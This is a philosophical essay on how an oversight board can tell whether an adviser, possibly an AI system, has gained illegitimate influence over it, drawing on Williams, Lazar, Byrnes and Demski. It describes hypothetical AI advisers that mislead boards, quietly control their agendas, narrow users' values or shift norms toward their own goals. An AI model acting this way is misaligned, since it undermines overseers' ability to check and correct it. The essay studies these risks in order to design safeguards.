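People often defend an influence over an overseer by pointing out that the overseer approves of it, but approval alone can be a poor guide. The members chose to attend the firm's courses, rated them highly and voted to continue them, and they reappoint the adviser every year. Normally this would be good evidence that nothing was wrong, but an influence that changes people's judgement can also change their judgement of the influence. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave more approving ratings to conversations with a greater potential for distortion.

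Bernard Williams, in *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005), proposed a principle for such cases. He began from the idea that political rule must differ from one group's terrorising another. The citizens of ancient Sparta openly treated the Helots, whom they had enslaved, as enemies, and at one time Spartan officials renewed a declaration of war on them when taking office. Sparta did not claim authority over the Helots as a state does over its subjects. A state that does claim authority, and says that its subjects would be wrong to resist, owes each of them a justification beyond its power to coerce them.

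But those in power can indoctrinate people into accepting a justification. Williams therefore adds the critical theory principle, named after the Frankfurt School's tradition of social criticism. Under this principle, people's acceptance of a justification does not count if the coercive power being justified produced that acceptance. Otherwise, any power good enough at shaping opinion could make itself legitimate.

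The principle has to be extended somewhat to cover the invented board, since neither the firm nor the adviser can coerce the members, but its rationale still applies, as a calculation shows. Suppose an outsider thinks the firm's courses are equally likely to be a proper or an improper influence. If members would praise the courses with probability 0.9 in either case, their praise gives the outsider no evidence either way. If they would praise improper courses with probability only 0.6, praise raises the chance that the courses are proper from 0.5 to 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.30) = 0.6. Suppose instead that the outsider consults comparable experts who never attended, and that they would approve of the course materials with probability 0.8 if the courses were proper and 0.2 if they were not. Their approval would raise the chance from 0.5 to 0.8.

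The calculation also suggests a less rigid version of the principle, in which approval counts for less the more the influence contributed to it. This helps in deciding when a power has "produced" acceptance in the relevant sense, which Williams admitted is a problem. Most opinions have more than one cause, and members may approve of their adviser partly because it has influenced them and partly because it has been right.

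Members who wanted their approval of the adviser to count would need reasons for it that did not come from the adviser. If they trust the adviser because its mistakes have been rare, they should ask who compiled the list of mistakes. If the adviser did, their trust is circular, even if the list is accurate. Outsiders would look for approval from people the adviser had not influenced, such as new members or experts from another country. They might also ask former members, although someone who spent ten years with the adviser would still not be independent of it after retiring.

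Aytac argues that the principle is really about how people form beliefs, and that it therefore condemns some powers that do not dominate anyone. Drawing on psychological research on social identity, Aytac describes people who accept a state's justification because its power over others is an important part of their identity. A citizen might, for example, take great pride in the state's conquests. The principle discounts this citizen's acceptance because the state's power helped produce it, even though the state did not coerce the citizen into it. Aytac would revise the principle so that it rules out only acceptance that results from domination, including subtle forms of coercion.

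This is a serious objection to using the principle as a complete theory of the state's legitimacy. It matters less for oversight, where the principle can be used more modestly, to test whether an overseer's approval is good evidence that the influence is proper. A board that approves of its adviser out of pride in their joint work may not be dominated, but its approval is still weak evidence. Influence that fails the test may still be proper, but its defenders need another justification.

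Some critics of Williams say that his account of legitimacy implicitly relies on moral claims, although he wanted it not to depend on a morality prior to politics. Hall (2015), in *Bernard Williams and the basic legitimation demand*, argues that these critics misdescribe the account. *Critical Responsiveness* also tries to assess legitimacy without moral commitments, by examining how people come to believe that a power is legitimate and filtering their preferences accordingly. Such a method, if it works, would help where people disagree about what the public interest requires, as they do over AI. Two people who disagree about how long safety tests should last could still agree that the firm's courses themselves produced most of the board's praise for them.

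### Whether the principle condemns education

The principle might seem to rule out too much. Schools teach pupils to value schooling, and the law compels pupils to attend. Adults who are grateful for their education judge it by standards they learned from it. If none of their approval counts, it seems that nobody can ever justify teaching anyone anything that matters.

This objection doesn't apply to most teaching, because the principle covers only cases where people accept a justification of power because that same power led them to accept it. Pupils who learn geometry accept theorems, which are not about the teacher's authority. A lesson on why citizens ought to obey the state is closer to what Williams had in mind, especially if a state school teaches it. Aytac gives indoctrination through compulsory schooling as an example of what the principle targets, and points out that this indoctrination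 depends on threats, since the state can force parents to send their children.

In an earlier book, Williams had proposed separating good teaching from indoctrination by asking whether people would give up a belief if they properly understood how they had come to hold it. He accepted that education often begins with some compulsion and that persuasion is itself a kind of power, so neither is enough to discredit a belief. Mathematics and geography pass his test because there is no obvious reason to teach them unless they are probably true, and because students also learn from the lessons other ways of finding out whether they are.

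The firm's courses could include both kinds of teaching. A session on how to calculate the error rate of a safety test gives members a method that they can check against a textbook and then use against the firm. Learning who had taught them would give them no reason to abandon it. In a session on how much delay is reasonable, however, the firm would benefit from teaching that delays are usually excessive whether or not this was true, and members may have no independent way to check. If they realised that their only reason for believing it was the firm's teaching, they ought to hold it less firmly, though they could later find better reasons to believe it.

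Moral education is a harder case, because someone whose parents taught them to value honesty will probably still value it after learning exactly how their parents did so, but a member who has fully adopted the firm's outlook may also approve of how that happened. As Aytac notes, Williams did not think it enough to judge a justification by people's current beliefs. If the courses have changed the standards members use when they reflect, they will endorse almost anything the courses taught. But if outsiders impose entirely different standards, they are no longer asking what the members would think, and Polsby's objection applies again.

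Members may be able to criticise the courses' influence gradually, from within their own outlook. They could start with beliefs that the courses probably did not affect, such as that a supplier should not be the only judge of its own product, and then ask whether the way they formed their views on delay is consistent with those beliefs. This will not work if the courses have influenced every belief they might start from, but a few years of courses are unlikely to do that to adults who arrived with professional training.

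So the principle doesn't condemn education, but it does mean that a school can't rely on its graduates' praise as proof that it taught them well, which is a reason to have outside examiners. Lukes quotes the philosopher Charles Taylor on influences that we wouldn't think of as domination. People generally like the foods they ate as children, but if we said that their culture therefore dominated them, the word "domination" would lose its use. Liking rice doesn't frustrate any purpose the child had, whereas courses that made a board less willing to delay unsafe systems would frustrate the purpose for which the board exists.

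### What the power is for, how it works and who holds it

Useful courses could still come from the wrong people or work in the wrong way. *Automatic Authorities* (Lazar 2024) sets out standards for a power's purpose, its procedure and who holds it. The paper is about automated systems that have power over people by determining much of what they may know and have, and which options are open to them. An AI system that summarises evidence for a board fits this description, and one that drafts the board's agenda might too.

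Lazar argues that power over people calls for justification even when it does good. It can interfere with individual freedom. It can also create a one-way hierarchy between people who should be equals, however well the stronger party behaves. And it can prevent a community from governing itself, if somebody else sets the terms on which its members live together. Good results may outweigh these objections, but Lazar thinks that only power with the right purpose, procedure and holder can fully answer them. His standards would require a board and its critics to establish different things:

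- **What the power is for.** The influence must serve justified ends. Members would have to show that the adviser's work helps the board do its legal job, for instance because the board now catches faults that it used to miss.
- **How the holder uses it.** Lazar takes his requirements from the rule of law. Similar cases should get similar treatment, and the people affected should be able to understand and contest a decision. The holder should be open to review and, after persistent misconduct, to dismissal. Outsiders could compare how the adviser presents evidence about powerful and weak companies, and find out what happens to complaints.
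- **Who holds it.** The holder must have the authority to make this kind of decision. Members would have to identify the law or vote that lets the adviser decide what they discuss, and outsiders could ask whether the board was entitled to hand that choice over.

Lazar illustrates the question of authority with COVID-19 contact-tracing apps. Apps that sent information to human contact tracers would probably have been the most effective, but they could have created a central database of whom people had met. The apps needed Apple's and Google's cooperation to work properly on most phones, and the two companies chose a decentralised system, which protected privacy better but could not support human tracers. Lazar leaves open whether this was the right balance, but argues that the public health authorities of democracies should have made the decision rather than Apple and Google.

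Defenders of the companies could reply that a later government might have misused a central database, and that refusing to build one protected people from the same authorities Lazar would have put in charge. If so, the companies made the right decision without having the authority to make it. An adviser might similarly spare everyone a bad rule by keeping a reckless proposal off the board's agenda. Lazar's standards do not provide a formula for weighing a good outcome against a lack of authority, but they do show what still needs to be put right afterwards. Even if the adviser's judgement was excellent, the board should find out that the adviser used its control of the agenda in this way, and decide whether to allow it in future.

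Lazar also measures power by its degree, scope and concentration. A system that changes each person's choice only slightly may still have a large effect on a population, as when a small push to every voter decides an evenly divided election. The same could happen to oversight bodies. If forty boards use one company's model to summarise evidence, and the model gives slightly too little weight to rare accidents, each board may miss the problem. Outsiders who can compare all forty are more likely to detect it, so a board cannot judge whether its adviser's power is legitimate by examining that adviser alone.

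An AI adviser may have particular trouble with the standard of procedure. Lazar observes that one might doubt whether complex and inscrutable systems can meet it at all, which is one reason for wanting them to be explainable. If a board asks why an item was missing, a human adviser may not answer honestly, and an AI system may give an answer that doesn't describe what led to the omission. The board could avoid part of this problem by keeping every submitted item and having a human record a reason for each rejection. Somebody could then challenge that reason, even if nobody could explain how the model had ranked the items.

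A vote can document an adviser's authority without showing that the authority is legitimate. Suppose the members voted unanimously last year to let the adviser control the agenda. If they were already adopting most of its recommendations without discussion, the vote may be a result of the power it was supposed to authorise, and would count for little under Williams's principle. A vote taken before the adviser started work would be better evidence, but it could not show that the members would agree to the much greater influence the adviser has gained since. The board could therefore grant the authority for a fixed term, renewable only if people who have not worked with the adviser agree.

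## A manipulation test and a power test compared

Whether the board should renew its adviser's authority is a question about power that can arise even if the adviser has never manipulated anyone. An investigator applying a manipulation test would ask whether somebody's conduct fits a definition of manipulation. An investigator applying a power test would first work out how far an influence changes, or could change, what the members discuss, decide or want. They would then judge whether that power is legitimate by asking what it is for, who can check or end it, and whether people it has not shaped approve of it.

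### The six cases under both tests

The manipulation verdicts in this table summarise definitions that partly disagree. The power verdicts, like the manipulation verdicts, are inferences.

| Case | Is it manipulation? | Does it give power over the board? | Is that power legitimate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. False briefing | Yes, on most definitions | Yes, if the truth would have changed the vote | No |
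| 2. Missing question | Only if deliberate, and doubtful even then on some definitions | Yes, if the board would otherwise have taken it up | Not unless others can add items |
| 3. Silent members | No | Yes, if they would otherwise have spoken | Depends on what they fear |
| 4. Courses and postings | Depends on the firm's motives or on whether its outlook is faulty | Yes, if similar experts who never attended think differently | Not unless somebody independent reviews them |
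| 5. Growing deference | Mostly no | Yes, and more each year | Only while members can still check and replace the adviser |
| 6. Sound argument | No, or usually no | Yes | Yes, because members can check it |

The false briefing shows that the power test can miss failed attempts at manipulation. Suppose a member phones the laboratory, learns that the system failed its test, and tells the others, who block the release. The lie did not change the decision, and the board showed that it can check its adviser. An investigator looking only for unchecked power might find little wrong, yet most people would want the adviser dismissed. A ban on manipulative acts can cover failed attempts as well as successful ones.

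Whether the firm's power over the silent members is legitimate depends on the resistance they expect. If they think the firm would argue against longer testing at a hearing and then appeal to a court, they fear something it is entitled to do. If they think the firm would ruin their careers, its power over them is illegitimate, even though it has not threatened anyone. There is no act to punish in either case.

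The sound argument changes what the members want, just as the courses do, so it passes the power test only because of the question about legitimacy. If the board cannot replace the adviser who makes the argument, the adviser's position is illegitimate, but the argument is still sound and the members would be foolish to ignore it. A power test therefore works better for judging standing arrangements than for judging particular statements.

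Leaving aside the sound argument, the manipulation test clearly catches one case, the false briefing. It may catch the missing question and the courses, but it misses the silent members and the deference to a human adviser. The power test can catch all five. This comparison is unfair to the manipulation test, since four of the cases were included because definitions of manipulation have trouble with them. A list chosen to be difficult for the power test would include the lie that nobody believed. It might also include an excellent new adviser whose work nobody on the board can yet check, and a scientist so respected that members hesitate to disagree.

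### Two kinds of error

A rule can fail by permitting harmful influence or by preventing good influence. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* similarly argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor hold back legitimate ones. A board that treated every change of mind as suspect would hold back legitimate changes.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 200 influences reach the board in a year and 20 of them damage its independence. A narrow manipulation test might flag 5 of the 20 harmful influences and 2 of the 180 harmless ones, so 5 of its 7 flags, or about 71%, would be correct. A power test might flag 16 of the harmful influences and 18 of the harmless ones. It would find about three times as many harmful influences, but only 16 of its 34 flags, or about 47%, would be correct.

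Real figures could be quite different, but harmless influence is surely much more common than harmful influence, so even a modest false-alarm rate produces many false alarms. These matter a great deal if the penalty is dismissal, but much less if somebody only takes a second look at the agenda.

### What an investigator has to find out

To prove manipulation, an investigator usually needs evidence of an act and of a state of mind. If the adviser's first draft gave the correct test result and the final briefing did not, comparing the two may provide both kinds of evidence.

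An AI adviser may have no state of mind for an investigator to find. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, asks how to judge cases in which a system misleads people without an identifiable human intention to explain it. Klenk also holds that an influence meant to improve someone's health or learning may still use manipulative means, for instance by bypassing the person's reasoning or consent. An investigator could instead study the adviser's behaviour. If the adviser writes a gentler briefing when the same test results carry the powerful firm's name, the board has a problem whatever caused the difference.

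A power test requires a counterfactual and a standard of legitimacy. An investigator can rerun an AI adviser with one fact changed, but cannot rerun ten years of the members' lives without the courses. People also disagree about what counts as legitimate. However, records usually show whether a member can add an agenda item, obtain a second opinion or dismiss the adviser, so an investigator can often establish that a power is unchecked before knowing how large it is.

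In *4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*, Nora Ammann defends a standard of this sort, under which a change in someone's values is illegitimate if something significantly impedes the person's ability to direct the change and correct its course. This can happen without anyone intending harm. An AI assistant that has to guess what its user wants will guess better if the user's tastes become simpler, so it might narrow them until the user always asks for a burger and fries. Similarly, an adviser whose training rewarded it for predicting which recommendations the board would accept could predict better if the board had fewer opinions.

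A researcher who replied to Ammann doubted that today's recommender systems work like this. Most choose whatever a person is most likely to click on next, and clickbait can make people less predictable later. But the researcher also pointed out that even entirely benevolent firms would face the underlying problem that nobody can specify exactly which changes in values are legitimate. If a test leaves out intent, investigators no longer have the hard task of establishing it, but they do have to decide which changes are legitimate.

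### Small influences on many people

The philosophers Claire Benn and Seth Lazar argue that manipulation of individuals is only part of what is wrong with automated influence. They define automated influence as using AI to analyse people's data and then target them with advertisements, products or content meant to shape their behaviour. They don't think manipulation has to be covert, since many mental shortcuts can be exploited just as well in people who know about them. But they find that targeted advertising seldom has much effect on any one person, especially when the stakes are high.

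They worry more about what they call stochastic manipulation, in which each attempt will probably fail but the attempts together shift what a group does. If a message has a 1% chance of changing each vote and reaches 500,000 voters, it will change about 5,000 votes. Hardly any of those voters individually has much to complain about, but the sender has a lot of power.

Benn and Lazar also argue that a low chance of success makes the wrong to each person smaller. Suppose someone tries to manipulate many people, with little chance of success in each case, and succeeds with one. If that success were as grave as a near-certain manipulation, and failed attempts were nearly as grave as successful ones, then everyone who was unaffected would have almost as serious a complaint as the victim of a near-certain manipulation, which Benn and Lazar find implausible. Someone who thinks failed attempts are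 much less serious than successful ones could reject the argument, but its conclusion seems right.

On Benn and Lazar's account, a power test also depends on a shared standard in a way that a manipulation test doesn't. A person who is lied to has a complaint regardless of anyone else's view of how society should distribute power. But nobody has a personal claim to one particular distribution of power, they say, so a community has to settle that together. A member who says the adviser controls too much of the agenda is therefore relying on a standard that others have to share.

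Someone defending the manipulation test could reply that small effects can matter more on a board than in a large population. If a board is divided four to three, changing the vote of one member of the majority changes the result, so an effect that would be trivial in an advertising campaign could decide a release. This is a good reason to keep watching for manipulation of individual members, but doing so helps less against a model that slightly biases many boards at once.

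Benn and Lazar admit that their diagnosis leads to an impasse. The problems they describe seem to need a central authority to hold everyone to common standards, but they don't want to give technology companies or governments that much more power. An oversight board has an easier task, since it can often divide a power among several people instead of giving it to a stronger authority.

### Whether a capable AI could follow either test

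In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, looks for a definition of manipulation precise enough to build into a very capable AI and concludes that there probably isn't one. Byrnes concludes the same about empowerment, so this more basic doubt applies to a power test too.

Byrnes argues that people ordinarily consider a person's action manipulated when it traces back to someone else's free will rather than the person's own. If Bob lies about what a button does and somebody presses it, we hold Bob responsible, not the person who pressed it. This view treats the will as uncaused, but desires have causes, from upbringing to hunger hormones. An AI that could predict people very well would treat a conversation as one more such cause, and the distinction between counsel and manipulation might no longer constrain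 it. People who are good at influencing others already tend to call what they do inspiration or leadership.

Byrnes considers several ways round this and finds a fault in each. Penalising an AI for any change in what people want would discourage it from giving them true information. Max Harms, who had proposed such a penalty as a stopgap, replied that it should cover changes to people's basic values but not to their plans. An AI could then tell someone that a shop was closed, but could not tell them intense stories about the suffering of pigs to make them care more about pigs. Byrnes accepted that the objection might have been overstated, but still had no idea how to give an AI such an abstract goal.

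Another option is an AI that doesn't care what people end up wanting. Byrnes objects that a good explainer does care whether the listener understands and works to make sure they do. One reader suggested that the AI could try to make people fully understand the evidence without aiming at any particular conclusion. For the board's adviser, this would mean training it on whether members could explain a test result afterwards, not on whether they took its advice.

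The replies also include a check that an auditor could try, which is to let an AI adviser talk to simulated members with very different priorities and see whether they all reach the same conclusion. If the AI is counselling people, their conclusions should depend on what they are like, whereas manipulation will bring everyone to the same one. It would be worrying if the members all came to favour the same length of delay, because that depends partly on values, but not if they all came to agree on a test's error rate, which is a factual matter. The sound argument in case 6 might also bring everyone to one conclusion, so the auditor would have to know which parts of a question are factual.

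Byrnes's greatest fear is that an AI which respects social norms but also has some goal of its own might gradually shift the norms towards that goal. The firm's courses could grow this way. Suppose the board allows each member 20 hours of courses a year, and each year's committee raises the limit by 10% because it thinks the increase is reasonable. After ten years the limit is about 52 hours, though no single increase reached five hours and nobody broke a rule.

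A reader gave Byrnes the most practical answer, agreeing that there is no sharp line but thinking that people could use judgement to draw an adequate one. Institutions do this all the time with words like "reasonable". Byrnes is also asking what goal to give a future AI loosely modelled on human motivation, and makes no claim about language models. A rule for a board can be much rougher. But this answer doesn't remove the worry about shifting norms, because the norms of the people judging may have shifted too. That worry applies equally to judgements of manipulation and of legitimacy, and is a reason to have someone other than the board make some of them.

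Another reader compared the post's concepts with Lukes's three dimensions of power and was surprised that many of them concerned only the first and third, leaving out the second, control of the agenda. The omission matters for oversight because an AI could control which questions people get to decide without ever trying to change anyone's desires.

Abram Demski, replying to Byrnes, would judge how people revise their opinions instead of looking only for manipulation. Many people refuse heroin even though they know they would enjoy it and want more, because they don't regard that change in their wants as legitimate. *Legitimate Deliberation* applies this idea to an AI that learns from human feedback. If the AI trusts all future feedback equally, it has no reason to avoid manipulating people into approving of its actions. It should therefore discount feedback it obtained by manipulation or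 by taking over the means of giving feedback.

This is close to Williams's idea that approval counts for little when the power in question produced it. It has the advantage of covering bad reasoning that nobody caused on purpose. But Demski expects legitimacy to be as complex as human values, lists dozens of features that might contribute to it, and warns that even a few gaps in a list of forbidden methods could be catastrophic. Byrnes thought "legitimacy" was a better term than "manipulation", but not the precise definition that was the post's goal.

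### Redesigning the concept of manipulation

If the usual definitions of manipulation miss influence that nobody intends, we could change them. *Manipulative Machines*, a chapter in *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, tentatively favours an ameliorative analysis, which means revising a concept to make it more useful. In this case, the revised concept should help us make better sense of manipulation by machines.

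A definition revised to protect overseers could call an influence manipulative if it changes what the board discusses, decides or wants in a way that the members could not notice and correct without the influencer's help. This would cover a question that is missing only because the adviser copied last year's agenda, and the growing deference once the members had lost the ability to check. The sound argument would not count as manipulative. The definition would still not cover the silent members, because they know why they are silent.

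A definition of manipulation that covers unintended agenda exclusion is nearly a power test under another name. People hear "manipulation" as an accusation, which an adviser who carelessly copied an old agenda does not deserve. Under the wider definition, the board would treat careless people as schemers. That would change if the word stopped sounding like an accusation, but then real schemers would benefit.

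Its supporters could answer that an auditor can describe a briefing system as manipulative without calling anyone a manipulator, just as an inspector can declare a staircase dangerous without accusing the builder of a crime. That distinction might work for AI systems, because the developer can change the system and the system has no reputation to defend. It would be harder to maintain for a human adviser. A board could avoid the problem by writing "unchecked control of the agenda" instead.

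### Reasons to keep a ban on manipulation

A manipulation test identifies someone who did something wrong, so the board can dismiss that person and others can see why. A finding that the members defer too much to an adviser doesn't show that anyone did wrong, and the adviser could fairly ask what they should have done besides give good advice.

A ban also lets an adviser know in advance what is forbidden. The adviser can tell before sending a briefing whether it contains a deliberate falsehood, but can hardly know how much the members' independence has declined since last year. This may be decisive for an AI adviser. A system that works on one document at a time can check that document for misleading statements, but unless somebody gives it the board's records, it cannot tell that the members have accepted fifty recommendations in a row.

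The board can enforce a ban early because a ban applies to single acts, so one false claim in one course is enough to act on. Showing that the courses changed the members' outlook may take ten years and a comparison group.

A power test can also be abused. Almost anyone who wins an argument has some influence, so the loser could use the test to complain about the winner. A board that disliked an outspoken scientist might decide that the scientist had become too powerful. Accusations of manipulation can be abused too, but the accuser has to point to something the accused did.

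These are good reasons to keep the ban, but they don't show that it is enough. With clear notice, a well-advised firm also knows what it can do without breaking the ban. A firm that never lies, declares every posting and otherwise relies on its reputation can comply fully and still end up with a board that rarely challenges it.

### A combined rule for the board

The board could apply the manipulation test to people's conduct and the power test to its own arrangements. It would then punish people only for manipulative acts. If it found illegitimate power but no manipulation, it would change its procedures without accusing anyone.

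The first is a ban on knowingly giving the board false information, or on leaving out a fact or an agenda item to stop members from considering it. This covers the false briefing, and the missing question if the adviser omitted it on purpose. It would also cover postings that the firm offered so that members would go easy on former colleagues, if someone could prove the motive. The board would have to keep drafts and pay for inquiries. Nervous advisers may also put every fact they have into a briefing, which makes the important ones harder to find. The ban does nothing about omissions from habit, silence or deference.

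Agenda rights would deal with accidental omissions. Any member could put an item on the agenda without the adviser's consent, anonymously if they wished, and so could any group of, say, twenty outside scientists. If the board normally takes twelve items at a meeting, reserving one place for these proposals would use about 8% of its agenda. Companies might arrange for friendly groups to fill that place, so the board would need to know who was paying the proposers. Agenda rights also wouldn't help with questions that nobody has thought of.

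Anonymity might also help the silent members. A member who expects a benefit of 1.5 and trouble of 2 from proposing longer testing says nothing. If anonymity halves the trouble to 1, the benefit exceeds it and the member has reason to make the proposal. But on a board of seven, colleagues may easily guess who made it. Anonymity doesn't reduce the firm's ability to fight the proposal either, so a member who expected a benefit of only 0.5 would still say nothing.

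Rotation is meant to address the courses and the growing deference. The board would change its adviser at fixed intervals, and members returning from a posting would not vote on the firm's systems for a time. In Oberman's model, the board followed its adviser about 63% of the time after 100 meetings. That figure would peak at about 40% if the board changed advisers every 50 meetings and its reliance started again from zero each time.

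That assumes the members rely on this adviser in particular. If they have forgotten how to read a safety test, they will defer to the next adviser just as much, so they should also decide a few cases each year with no adviser at all. These decisions will be slower and sometimes worse, which matters when a dangerous system is involved, so the board should choose cases where it can reverse a mistake. The board also loses experience each time it changes advisers. Rotating the members more quickly could make them more dependent, since newcomers know the least and may therefore rely more on the adviser.

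The last part is a periodic review by people whom neither the adviser nor the firm has influenced. Every three years, say, they would examine a sample of decisions and rejected agenda items and decide whether the adviser and the courses should continue. They could detect a shared outlook that the members no longer notice, and deference the members have come to approve of.

One model for such a panel is the deliberative poll, which the Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* proposes as a benchmark for good influence. Participants rate a set of proposals from 0 to 10, read balanced briefing materials, discuss the proposals in small groups with people who may disagree, question experts, and then rate the proposals again. If panel members came to favour longer tests after this process while the board had moved the other way, the board would need to explain the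 difference. The Cosmos Institute acknowledges that the benchmark assumes changes in participants' ratings come mainly from good influences such as new information, reflection and discussion.

For the board, the weak points are the briefing materials and the list of proposals. Whoever writes them controls the panel's agenda, and if the adviser helps, they will probably omit the same question. The organisers should take some of the proposals from outsiders and from other countries' boards. If the firm funds much of the field, it may also be hard to find experts it has not influenced. A panel of ordinary citizens would need more time and teaching.

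Later panels' views could also drift along with everyone else's, as Byrnes fears. To detect this, the organisers could give each new panel the first panel's questions and materials before it sees anything more recent. Different answers wouldn't prove anything had gone wrong, because people may have learned something since. But if a panel in year twelve accepted 52 hours of courses and the first panel, with the same materials, had thought 20 was plenty, the board could ask what had happened in between.
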